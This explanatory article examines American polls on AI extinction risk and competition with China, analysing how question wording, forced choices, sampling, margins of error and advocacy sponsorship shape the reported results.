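# Public Opinion on AI Extinction Risk and Competition with China

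## What the polls compare and how they ask

Pollsters in the United States regularly ask how much people fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity, and how much it matters to them that their country stays ahead of China in developing it. Most Americans are worried, yet most also call the American lead important. When pollsters make them choose between caution and speed, most choose caution, though not in every poll. Some readers of these polls conclude that the public puts safety first. Others conclude that it wants America to win, and still others that it cares more about jobs and misuse than about extinction or China. Which reading fits depends a good deal on what people heard or read before they answered.

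### Extinction risk and the China race argument

Extinction risk is the possibility that AI kills all or nearly all people. The idea is decades old, but it reached a wide audience on May 30, 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most advanced systems.

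Pollsters have since asked members of the public whether they agree with the sentence. It contains no estimate of how likely extinction is or of what preventing it would require giving up, so someone can agree with it and still want America to build AI as fast as it can. Asking people whether they agree with a statement can also affect their answers. *Writing Survey Questions*, a guide from the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, warns that some people, especially the less informed, tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them.

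Other pollsters word the question differently. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured concern about a threat to human survival, while a poll for the news outlet Politico used the phrase "destroy humanity". An older poll that the Center for AI Safety cited in 2023 asked whether AI threatens humanity's future, and a person could say yes while thinking of mass unemployment or tyranny. Because the wordings differ so much, the percentages should not be combined into a single trend.

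The China race argument is that the United States must not slow or restrict AI, because China would then take the lead. It combines a prediction (if America slows, China passes it) with a judgement (a Chinese lead would be worse than the dangers of going fast). People can accept one and reject the other, and a single poll question seldom separates the two. The argument also depends on the United States being ahead, which much of the public doubts. Pew Research Center (2026) found that three times as many Americans said China was more advanced in AI as said the United States was, and many were unsure.

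The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July, gives the official version of the argument. It opens by describing the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, which it then compares to the space race. It treats regulation mainly as an obstacle, calling AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". The introduction mentions global competitors without naming China, which appears later, for instance in a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) summarizes the policy as a bid for supremacy "in the race with China". The plan also gives some attention to safety, recommending research into controlling AI systems and monitoring for unforeseen risks.

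President Trump made the argument more bluntly on September 13, 2026, the day after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on companies and governments to slow the growth of AI's capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had agreed with Amodei's concerns. In response, Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI, wins" (WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that if Congress raced to regulate, "we will lose the race to China".

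Trump and Amodei both accepted guardrails of some kind, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026), though Trump gave no specifics. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Amodei asked for safety standards among democratic governments and for negotiations with "authoritarian powers" such as China. So they disagreed partly about whether a slowdown could include China, and a poll question that offers only "slow down and fall behind" or "keep going" omits Amodei's proposal.

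Several of the most important polls date from those weeks. Public First, a London research firm, questioned 2,064 adults for Politico from September 13 to 15, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). *Trump and AI* (2026) surveyed likely voters on September 15 and 16, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) came out the same week. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 69% of respondents had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

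That is a lot of attention for a technical subject, so people had at least heard the arguments. But Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024) cautions that dramatic events can move opinion, especially on topics people are just learning about, and that such shifts sometimes fade. Polls from before September 2026 are therefore worth comparing with newer ones.

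### Ratings, choices and prices

A rating question asks people to judge one thing at a time. For example, a poll might ask, "On a scale from 0 to 10, how important is it that the United States leads the world in AI?" The research institute RAND used a scale like this in spring 2025. In its report *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 37% of respondents gave American leadership a 10, and 72% gave it at least a 6. Pew Research Center offered words instead of numbers in 2026, and 43% called American leadership extremely or very important. A score of 6 is only one step above the middle of the scale and much weaker than "very important," so the difference between 72% and 43% doesn't show a decline.

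Pollsters can also ask people to rate several aims one after another, as the Associated Press and the research centre NORC did for a poll described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About 8 in 10 adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. These ratings show which aim has more support, but respondents did not have to give up one aim for another.

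A forced-choice question makes people choose between two aims, as in "Which matters more to you, that AI is safe or that the United States stays ahead?" If a woman rates both aims 10 out of 10, the top of the scale, the pollster can't tell which she would give up. Asked to choose, she picks safety, though she may prefer it only slightly. If every American were like her, the rating question would show 100% in favour of American leadership and the forced choice would show 0%, although nobody had changed their mind or answered dishonestly.

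In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents chose safe and responsible development over staying ahead. In RAND's, 72% rated American leadership at 6 or more. If the same people had answered both questions, at least 45% of them would have to be in both groups, since 72 and 73 add up to 145.

A forced choice counts a slight preference as much as a strong one, and the wording of the options also matters. *Trump and AI* offered only the words "safety" and "innovation", along with "not sure". In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, the alternative was staying ahead of the rest of the world. Neither alternative mentioned China, so these results are little direct evidence about people who worry about China in particular.

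A trade-off question is a forced choice with a stated downside, such as "Should the United States slow AI down to make it safer, even if China then develops more powerful AI first?" Stating the downside can change answers substantially. In a January 2003 example from Pew Research Center, 68% of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, but 43% did when the question added "even if it meant that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties".

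It also matters whether a question states a downside for both options or only one. Public First asked Americans to choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing responsibly, even if the latter meant countries like China taking the lead. The frontier came out ahead, 43% to 35%, but the question gave no downside to speed. A two-sided version would add that racing ahead might raise the chance of a catastrophe. The polling company YouGov quotes another pollster's two-sided question about COVID-19, which offered a choice between controlling the virus "even if" it meant some restrictions and having no restrictions "even if" that hurt efforts to control the virus. Forcing a choice between two statements can also hide mixed views. YouGov's analysts noted, about a different question they had written themselves, that some respondents might want to agree with parts of both statements.

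Pollsters use split-sample experiments to find out how a phrase affects answers. They might ask a random half of their respondents "Should the government slow down AI?" and the other half "China is investing heavily in AI. Should the government slow down AI?" Because respondents are assigned at random, the two groups are alike on average, and a clear difference in their answers must come from the added sentence. Pew Research Center ran a similar test in January 2002, asking people which should matter more to President Bush, domestic policy or foreign policy. 34% of respondents chose foreign policy, but 52% chose "the war on terrorism" when that phrase replaced "foreign policy". Whether an AI question mentions "China" or "the rest of the world" could plausibly affect answers too, but only a test can show in which direction and by how much.

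A before-and-after question costs less but gives weaker evidence. A pollster asks, "Do you want AI developed as quickly as possible?", presents the China race argument, then repeats the question to the same people. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling effort, did this and found more support for rapid development the second time. But it had no comparison group that didn't hear the argument. Some people may have changed their answer because the argument persuaded them, and others because they guessed what the pollster wanted or had another minute to think. Even a plain question can shift the next answer. Pew Research Center reports that in December 2008, 88% of Americans were dissatisfied with the state of the country when they had just rated President Bush, compared with 78% when they had not.

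### What chance can explain

A poll of 1,000 people can stand for a whole country if each person had a known chance of selection. The result will still miss the truth a little, because another draw would have brought in other people. The margin of error measures that miss. At the usual 95% level of confidence, if pollsters repeated the survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would fall within the margin of the true figure. For a simple random sample the formula is

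margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share giving an answer, n is the number of people, and 1.96 is the multiplier that belongs to 95%. The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly. With p = 0.5 and n = 1,000, the square root comes to 0.0158, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.031, or about 3 percentage points. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives the matching figure of 1,067 people for a margin of 3 points.

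The margin of error on the difference between two polls is wider than the margin on either poll alone, because both can be wrong, and in opposite directions. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so for two polls of 1,000 people, each with a margin of 3.1 points, the margin on the difference is √(3.1² + 3.1²), or about 4.4 points. A change from 50% to 53% between two such polls may be only sampling error. Subgroup results are even less precise. If a third of a poll's sample are Republicans, the margin for Republicans alone is more than 5 points.

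Those margins are textbook minimums. Pollsters weight their data, counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education, and weighting widens the margin. *Trump and AI* had 1,007 respondents and a stated margin of 4.0 points, the same as a simple random sample of about 600. The margin also leaves out errors that don't come from sampling, such as those caused by misleading wording or by certain kinds of people refusing to take part. Pew Research Center estimates that a poll's average total error is about twice what the stated margin implies.

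Even so, chance can explain only small differences between polls. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025, 2 in 10 voters preferred rapid AI development to stay ahead of countries like China. In the Public First question, 43% chose the frontier. That gap of about 23 points is about five times the margin for two polls of 1,000 people, and still more than double the margin after a generous allowance for other errors. The polls must have differed in their questions, the people they surveyed or their timing.

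### Who answers and who pays

Many AI polls use online panels, which are pools of people who take surveys over the internet. How these people are recruited matters more than the fact that they answer online. Some organisations, including Pew, recruit by random sampling from lists that cover nearly everyone. Others use opt-in panels, whose members signed up through an advertisement or for a reward. Pew Research Center has found that errors in opt-in surveys are about twice as large on average. Jon Krosnick, a survey researcher quoted in SAN's *Inside America's political polling problem*, also describes the average error of opt-in polls as much higher. The formula above does not strictly apply to opt-in polls, and PBS notes that some publish no margin of error at all. These problems are tolerable when the question is whether a large majority leans one way, but they are a real worry when the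 split is 43% to 35%.

The polls also sample different groups. Reuters/Ipsos surveyed adults. Fox News drew registered voters at random from a national voter file and interviewed most of them live. *Trump and AI* surveyed likely voters, whom pollsters can identify only by an educated guess, since roughly a third of eligible Americans don't vote even in presidential elections. A sample of adults is the right one for measuring what the public thinks, but likely voters are more relevant to a politician's electoral risk. The choice can affect the results because older people vote more, and in the Fox News poll voters aged 65 and over were more likely than young voters to favor forging ahead with AI.

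An advocacy poll is commissioned by a group that campaigns on the question being asked. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, often commissions such polls on AI. A sponsor chooses the topics and wording, and can decline to publish results it dislikes. It can easily write a question that nearly everyone will answer the way it wants, whether it favors caution ("Should companies be free to gamble with human survival for profit?") or racing China ("Should Washington tie America's hands while Beijing races ahead?"). A careful reader will want the full questionnaire, in order, to check whether both options sound reasonable, whether each states its drawbacks, and what respondents had read just before the question.

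An advocacy poll that passes this inspection is evidence like any other, and sometimes a disinterested pollster's results can be used to check it. TIME reported that 82% of Americans polled by the AI Policy Institute preferred to slow AI down, on a question that mentioned the risk of catastrophe. Fox News, which had no such campaign to run, found that 8 in 10 voters favored a careful approach over an alternative that mentioned China. The questions differ, so the Fox News poll doesn't replicate the institute's, but it makes the 82% figure hard to dismiss as the sponsor's invention.

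## The view that the public puts AI safety ahead of beating China

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) has argued since 2023 that Americans reject the argument that the US must race China on AI, and that the people building AI hold very different views from the public. Daniel Colson, its executive director, co-founded the institute to campaign for rules to prevent AI catastrophes, including human extinction. The polling firm Change Research holds a milder version of this view. It concludes from its 2025 and 2026 surveys that voters want both an American lead and safety rules, but that most would choose safety rules if they could have only one.

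The milder version is much easier to defend, as AIPI's own data show.

### AIPI's case in 2023 and 2024

YouGov surveyed 1,118 voters online for AIPI from September 2 to 6, 2023. Five of the questions presented, in different words, the idea that it is better for America to have the most powerful AI than for China to. Vox, which first published the results, reported that a majority rejected the idea all five times. On one of these questions, 67% said the country should restrict how powerful AI models can become even though American companies might then fall behind China, and 14% disagreed. The survey also found that 63% wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans. Colson told Vox that the lopsided answers had surprised him a little and that he saw "quite a large disconnect" between the AI labs and the public.

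The 67% result is probably the best single piece of evidence for this view. Respondents favored caution by more than four to one, even though the question presented it as causing American companies to lose ground to Chinese competitors. That is a mild, commercial setback, though, and a voter could accept it but still reject a policy that left the Chinese army with better AI than the American one.

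Colson drew a stronger conclusion in *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, an AI Policy Institute press release from that September. He said voters were concerned about AI's advance "but not about the U.S falling behind China". Yet 73% of the same voters wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American cloud computing, which those companies can use to train AI, and only 9% wanted to leave it open. These voters may want fewer powerful AI systems everywhere, including in China, since 65% also thought it more important to keep AI away from bad actors than to give everyone its benefits. Even so, voters who want to restrict Chinese companies in this way probably care how well China does.

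AIPI polled again in late June 2024, with a sample of 1,040 and a margin of error of 3.4 points, and gave the results to TIME. 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Because the share was the same in both parties, AIPI could fairly say that caution about AI was not a partisan cause.

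However, the question's wording favored the careful approach. AIPI described it as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so someone worried mainly about China could choose it without putting safety ahead of competition with China.

Voters in the June 2024 poll were also asked what America should do with its lead in AI. Half wanted to use it to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and aggressive testing. Only 23% wanted to build as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over Beijing, and the remaining 27% chose neither. Colson took the polling to show a desire for "some third way" between halting AI and leaving the industry alone, and the option of enforcing restrictions comes close to that. But that option assumes that America is ahead and can make other countries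 comply. Voters who want America to win first and impose safety rules afterward would also choose it, so the 50% includes an unknown number of people who want both.

By 2024, AIPI had good evidence that voters disliked a headlong AI race, but much less that they were unconcerned about China. In the June poll, 63% of respondents, including 73% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats, wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China.

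### Polls by organizations with no campaign to run

In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that works on American competitiveness in AI, surveyed a nationally representative sample of American adults. The non-profit presumably had no preference for slowing AI development. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant reducing the rules, and 11% were unsure. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents.

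Gallup stated a downside for each option, which makes this one of the fairer questions on the subject. It also asked whether it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 79% said yes. If everyone answered both questions, at least 59% of American adults want the United States to lead and also want the rules, even if they slow AI development. This strongly supports Change Research's version of the view and rules out Colson's, at least as a description of most people.

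Two features of the question made the rules easy to choose. First, choosing faster development meant cutting back rules, and 97% of respondents in the same survey agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules of some kind. Second, the stated drawback of choosing the rules was slower development. Gallup did not say that China would pull ahead as a result, and only 12% of respondents thought America was moving ahead of other countries to begin with. Some may have seen slower progress as only a delay.

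A Fox News (2025) poll did mention China. A Democratic firm and a Republican firm jointly interviewed 1,001 registered voters from December 12 to 15, 2025, and asked what the top priority for American AI policy should be. Eighty percent chose "careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States", and 19% chose rapid advancement to keep a global lead "ahead of China and other nations". According to Fox News, majorities in every group favored caution, with Democrats more inclined to it than Republicans.

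This was a forced choice, and Fox gave no downside for either option. It did not tell voters that careful development would make the country lose its lead, so a voter who thought America could be careful and stay ahead could answer on that basis.

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a Change Research survey that asked 2,702 registered voters from April 3 to 7, 2026, to choose between stricter AI rules and the American lead. A majority wanted the stricter rules even if that meant potentially ceding the lead to China. The firm had asked a similar question of 2,299 registered voters from March 23 to 28, 2025, and most preferred stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive globally. A majority in the 2025 survey also supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's AI development.

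Swartz reports majorities without percentages, so his summary could describe a 51% result or an 80% one. It suggests that Republican support for regulation may have fallen. Most Republicans wanted stricter rules in 2025, but for 2026 Swartz says only that more of them supported regulation than opposed it, which may not be a majority. If support did fall, the change in wording may explain it, since the 2026 question mentioned losing the lead to China and the 2025 question referred to competitiveness in general. Republican politicians had also spent the intervening year making the China race argument, which may have reduced support.

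A survey taken a month before Change Research's second one suggests that the majority may be thin. On March 9 and 10, 2026, RMG Research asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulations that might allow countries like China to become the world leader. Napolitan News Service (2026) reported that 43%, less than a majority, said limited regulation and 33% said strict regulation. The 10-point gap is more than chance would explain, since its margin of error is a little over 5 points in a sample this size.

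People who didn't pick a side account for some of the difference between 43% and 80%, but most of it remains without them. Fox recorded 1% of respondents as "don't know", while about a quarter of RMG's chose neither risk. Among those who picked a side, 57% chose caution in RMG's poll, compared with 81% in Fox's, 90% in Gallup's, 83% in AIPI's 2023 question and 68% in AIPI's 2024 question about the American lead.

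### What people mean by safety

The polls have a second weakness, which is more serious for anyone interested in extinction risk. A person who chooses safety may be thinking of a terrorist with instructions for making a virus, of stolen medical records, or of nothing specific. The cautious option each pollster offered is listed below.

| Poll | What caution meant | What it was up against | Result |
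|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, September 2023 | Restricting how powerful AI models can become | American companies keeping up with China | 67% to 14% |
| AIPI in TIME, June 2024 | Keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries | Being the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% of each party for caution |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Rules for AI safety and data security | The fastest possible development | 80% to 9% |
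| Fox News, December 2025 | Addressing risks and effects within the United States | A global lead over China and others | 80% to 19% |
| Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter rules for AI | The American lead over China | A majority for caution |

None of these options mentions extinction. AIPI's 2023 question comes closest because it concerns the power of the models, which is mainly what people who fear extinction want to limit. Fox asked about effects "within the United States", which suggests domestic problems rather than the end of humanity, and two questions earlier the interviewers had asked whether AI would increase income inequality. Some of the 80% were probably thinking about jobs and wages.

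Gallup's phrase "safety and data security" might well appeal to someone who expects Chinese hackers. In the same study, 40% of Americans thought AI-enabled attacks by foreign governments were very likely within two decades, and another 44% thought them somewhat likely. Someone who favored the rules for this reason would count as choosing safety over speed, even though their choice was partly about China.

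AIPI's own questionnaires mostly describe dangers that come from hostile people using AI. In a survey of 1,053 people on May 3, 2024, AIPI introduced a question about export controls by saying that terrorists could use powerful American models to help with cyber and biological attacks. It mentioned biological weapons and propaganda before asking whether companies should release their models for anyone to use and alter. These are real concerns, but a country can protect itself against them while racing China, and many China hawks want it to do both.

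The institute has also asked about extinction directly. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list updated into 2024, includes an AIPI poll of 1,001 voters from July 2023. In it, 70% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and 43% were extremely or very concerned about a threat to the existence of the human race. But of seven possible risks, hackers using AI to get at their personal data worried people most, at 81%.

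So a large minority of voters were thinking seriously about extinction, and more would endorse a statement about it. Neither figure shows whether those people would accept a Chinese lead in AI to lower the risk. To find out, a pollster would have to ask them to choose between the two in a single question that names both extinction and China, which none of the polls in the table did.

AIPI's polling gives a partial answer. It has twice asked whether regulation should deal with weaker, known threats or with more dangerous, unknown ones. Respondents chose the unknown threats both times, by 46% to 22% in September 2023 and by 53% to 19% in May 2024. People who cared only about scams and stolen data should have chosen the known ones. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) explains that in June 2026 AIPI defined mandatory standards as including safeguards against AI that evades human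 control, which is much closer to what researchers who warn of extinction worry about. But the same option also covered bioweapons, and a voter who had never thought about uncontrollable AI could support it for that reason alone.

A senator deciding whether to vote for mandatory safety tests may need to know only that voters want them, not why. Even if some voters fear extinction, others fear terrorists and others fear for their bank accounts, they all want the tests, and together they are a majority.

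Support for an AI safety policy seems to depend on how many different worries it addresses. In the July 2023 poll, 65% of voters supported requiring companies to show that an advanced model is safe before releasing it, and 11% opposed this. A legally enforced pause on advanced AI research had less support, with 49% in favor and 25% against. Some voters who supported the safety requirement but not the pause may have thought a pause too drastic. But a pause also makes most sense to people who think the technology could become uncontrollable, and it does little for someone who wants better data protection.

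### How often the result comes back

Supporters of this view reply that the wording of a single question can't explain a result found in several polls. AIPI found it in 2023 and 2024, Gallup and Change Research in 2025, Fox News at the end of 2025, and Change Research again in 2026. The polls differed in wording, methods and sponsors. Each question has faults, but supporters argue that the faults differ, so it would be odd if they all biased the results in the same direction.

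This view has some support. In both the Gallup and Fox polls, 80% favored caution, although only Gallup mentioned that it could mean slower development and only Fox mentioned China. Gallup's result does not appear to reflect a passing mood. Vigers and Lall connect the preference for rules with low trust in AI: only 30% of those who wanted the rules trusted AI at least somewhat, compared with 56% of those who wanted speed. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), based on a June 2026 survey of 3,152 adults for the same sponsor, reports that trust was still low and had hardly changed.

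Advocates sometimes count too many polls as confirmation of AIPI's findings. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, collects polls in favor of regulation, but some of them are AIPI's own and so can't independently confirm its findings. Others asked only whether the government should regulate AI, without weighing regulation against a Chinese lead. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported on a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of actors, musicians, writers and others whose work AI threatens. The poll found more support for guardrails than for the belief that leading China in technology is important, but respondents rated the two separately and weren't asked to choose between them.

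In May 2026, Fox asked 1,002 registered voters whether AI regulation should put protecting public interests or promoting innovation first. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 80% chose protecting the public and 19% chose innovation, the same split as in December. Among Democrats, 83% chose protection, as did 82% of independents and 77% of Republicans. The matching totals can mislead, because the age groups switched places between the two polls. In December, voters under 30 were more cautious than voters aged 65 and over. In May, 66% of the younger group and 88% of the older group chose protection.

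The 22-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Fox publishes results only for groups of at least 100 people, and with 100 in each group the margin of error on that gap would be about 11 points. The more natural explanation is that the two questions measured different things. In December, voters chose between caution and a lead over China, and older voters were more likely than younger ones to choose the lead. The May question didn't mention China, and older voters were the most cautious group. Events between the two polls may also have contributed. Either way, the mix of people in the two 80% majorities differed.

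The small share who want speed is the steadiest result in these surveys. It was 14% in AIPI's 2023 question, 23% in its 2024 question about the American lead, 9% for Gallup and 19% for Fox. The share who want caution depends much more on the options offered. In July 2023, AIPI found that 72% wanted to slow AI down and 12% wanted to develop it more quickly. Public First had included a middle option when it asked about the pace of development that March, and 39% chose to continue at around the same pace, while 33% chose slowing down and 11% chose accelerating. Many people who choose caution when given only two options are apparently content with the present pace.

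Support for developing AI quickly is higher when respondents are explicitly told that caution could put China ahead. It was 33% in RMG's survey and 43% in Public First's September 2026 question for Politico. The exception is AIPI's 2023 survey, which found 14% but asked about American companies falling behind rather than China leading the world.

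## The view that the public wants America to win the AI race

People who choose caution in a poll may still care a great deal about beating China. In October 2025, RAND asked whether the public shared the White House's belief that AI is a "must-win domain of strategic competition" and answered "a resounding yes", based on a survey of 2,000 Americans that spring. TechNet, a technology industry group, interprets its own polling similarly.

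People who hold this view are right that most Americans want their country to lead in AI. That doesn't mean Americans want fewer limits on AI, and when pollsters have asked the same people about both, the answers mostly suggest they don't.

### The case for this view

RAND asked members of its American Life Panel to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning "critical to U.S. national interest". Of those who responded, 72% gave at least a 6 and 37% gave a 10. RAND also asked how concerned they would be if China became the world leader in AI. Again, 72% gave at least a 6, and 38% gave a 10.

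Many of these people feel strongly. The average score for American leadership is about 7.3, and more than twice as many people gave a 10 as gave a score below 5.

The question about China is the more useful of the two. Most people would probably like their country to lead in any technology, and RAND offers no comparison with others, such as vaccines or shipbuilding. The China race argument depends on the judgement that a Chinese lead would be bad for America, and concern about such a lead is closer to that judgement.

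Other pollsters have found much the same. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 79% called it important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which surveyed 1,978 registered voters from November 22 to 24, found that 69% would be concerned if "adversaries like China" were winning the AI race. TechNet's figure is no higher than RAND's, even though TechNet's members build and sell the technology and its question used the strong word "adversaries". RAND initiated its study and paid for it from its own income and donations, so this concern is not a product of industry polling.

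Someone who holds this view can also discount the 80% who chose caution in Fox News's December 2025 poll, because the question did not include losing America's lead as a consequence of caution.

### Why people want to lead

RAND also asked people how familiar they were with AI applications such as ChatGPT, self-driving cars and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Those who said they were more familiar considered American leadership more important, even after RAND controlled for sex, education and age, but they weren't clearly more worried about China taking the lead.

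RAND concludes that many Americans want to lead in AI because they see opportunities in it, while their worry about China comes from their general view of the country. Someone who wants America to lead because she expects better medicine and more growth might oppose a rule that delayed the medicine, but learning that China was close behind would give her no particular reason to drop a safety test. People who distrust China would worry about a Chinese lead in almost anything, and their survey answers may have little to do with how dangerous or useful they think AI is.

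This reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly thin. People rated their own familiarity with AI, and enthusiasts are more likely both to try AI and to think it matters. In RAND's graph, worry about China also rose a little with familiarity, though less than the importance people placed on American leadership. RAND reports no test of whether the difference between the two slopes is statistically significant.

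RAND also notes that DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's stores when it was released in January 2025, and that a third of American adults report using the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. These facts fit poorly with RAND's headline, though they don't show hypocrisy, because one person's download doesn't change who leads in AI. They do suggest that people give up very little by rating their concern 10 out of 10.

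### Pew's lower figure

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) seems at first to correct RAND, because "a resounding yes" would be an odd description of its results. Of the 3,488 adults Pew surveyed from June 22 to 28, 2026, 43% called American leadership extremely or very important, 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not at all important.

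Much of the contrast, however, comes from where RAND and Pew Research Center each set the cutoff. RAND published the share of people at every score, so anyone can recalculate its result with a different cutoff. Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) separates "extremely" from "very" important, so its cutoff can be changed too.

| Poll | Answer | Share giving this answer or a stronger one |
|---|---|---|
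| RAND, spring 2025 | 10 | 37% |
| | 9 | 44% |
| | 8 | 56% |
| | 7 | 65% |
| | 6 | 72% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Extremely important | 22% |
| | Very important | 43% |
| | Somewhat important | 77% |

If "very important" corresponds to a score of 9, the two polls agree almost exactly, at 44% and 43%. If it corresponds to an 8, RAND's figure is 13 points higher. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 3 points between samples of this size, so a 13-point gap would need another explanation. No rule determines which score matches "very important", just as one teacher might reasonably give 8 out of 10 to good work and another might give it to average work.

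In Pew's survey, 77% of respondents called American leadership at least somewhat important, compared with 72% of RAND's respondents who gave it a 6 or more. But only 22% of Pew's respondents called it extremely important, while 37% of RAND's gave it a 10. People may choose the top of a numbered scale more readily than the word "extremely". RAND's other figures suggest this too, since only 7% of its respondents gave a 9, and 13% chose the midpoint of 5 while just 3% chose 4. Many of them seem to have treated the scale as a choice between yes, no and in between.

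The questions also differed in other ways. Pew Research Center's *Questionnaire* (2026) labelled every answer in words and asked "How important, if at all", which makes it easier to answer that leadership doesn't matter. Just before this question, it asked whether America or China was more advanced in AI, which would have put China in people's minds and, if anything, raised the importance they gave to leading.

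More than a year also passed between the polls. Americans may have become less supportive of the AI race, or their views may have stayed the same and the results differed because the questions did. Telling these explanations apart would require repeating RAND's question in 2026 or randomly assigning each half of one sample one of the two wordings.

### Who wants to win

The RAND and Pew surveys agree much more closely on which groups care most about American leadership. In both, men gave it more importance than women did, older people more than younger people, and more educated people more than less educated people. These patterns suggest that the surveys were measuring the same attitude, though its exact level remains unclear.

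Opinion differs most by age. In Pew's survey, 56% of people aged 65 and over called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. More of the under-30s, 36%, said it was of little or no importance. The share who called it extremely or very important was 54% among Republicans and Republican leaners, and 34% among Democrats and Democratic leaners. The claim that the public wants America to win the AI race is therefore reasonable for older Americans and Republicans, but not for young people.

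The partisan gap is harder to interpret because some Republicans may be following Trump, who has made dominance in AI a theme of his presidency, and some Democrats may be reacting against him. Opinions formed this way can change when the president's position changes.

Pew also found that 36% of adults thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought the two were about equal and 33% weren't sure. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say China was ahead (43% to 30%), and women were more likely than men (41% to 31%), but Democrats and women cared less about the United States leading. If fear of losing to China were the main reason people wanted to win, these groups would be expected to care more.

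These are averages for large groups, and within each group the people who think China is ahead may be the ones who care most. Pew's published figures don't break down the answers to one question by the answers to the other. Still, they offer little support for the expectation that news of a Chinese lead would rally the country.

YouGov surveyed 1,000 registered voters from May 1 to 5 for American Compass (2026), a think tank that campaigns for a ban on selling AI chips to China. Winning the AI race was very important to 32% and somewhat important to 18%, while 10% said it wasn't important. Another 25% rejected the idea of a race by choosing the answer "AI is not a 'race,' everyone benefits from technological progress". The group's summary gives the share who called winning important as 54%, but the figures in its chart and main text add up to 50%.

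That figure is well below those from RAND, Gallup and TechNet, whose questions didn't offer the extra answer. Because that answer makes an optimistic claim about technology, it could appeal to people who would be pleased if America came first, as well as to those who are indifferent to American leadership. Among Republicans, 49% called winning very important, compared with 21% of Democrats, a wider gap than Pew found.

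### Wanting to lead and wanting to slow down

People who gave American leadership a 10 were not agreeing to weaker safety rules in return. Pollsters have to ask about limits directly to learn whether people who want America to lead also oppose them.

YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News from September 16 to 18, 2026, a few days after Amodei called for a slowdown and Trump rejected one. Most said that the United States must develop AI faster than China. But respondents also wanted to slow AI down, though very few wanted to stop it completely, and more thought the government should restrict AI than promote it. Most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

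Someone can consistently want America to go faster than China and also to slow down if they believe America is far enough ahead to do both. But according to Pew, only 12% of Americans think their country is ahead at all. Those who think it is behind can get both only if China slows down even more. Others may take "slow down" to mean "be more careful", which doesn't have to take longer. And some people surely answered each question without comparing their answers. Whatever the explanation, CBS's respondents did not treat the race with China as a reason to go as fast as possible.

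The AP-NORC poll described in the Los Angeles Times in October 2026 suggests that Americans do not see AI mainly as a race. It found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. If they did see it mainly as a race, many of those who believe China is winning ought to find the pace too slow. But 36% told Pew that China was ahead, more than four times the share who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too slowly. Even among Republicans, who were more eager to compete with China, about half said "too fast".

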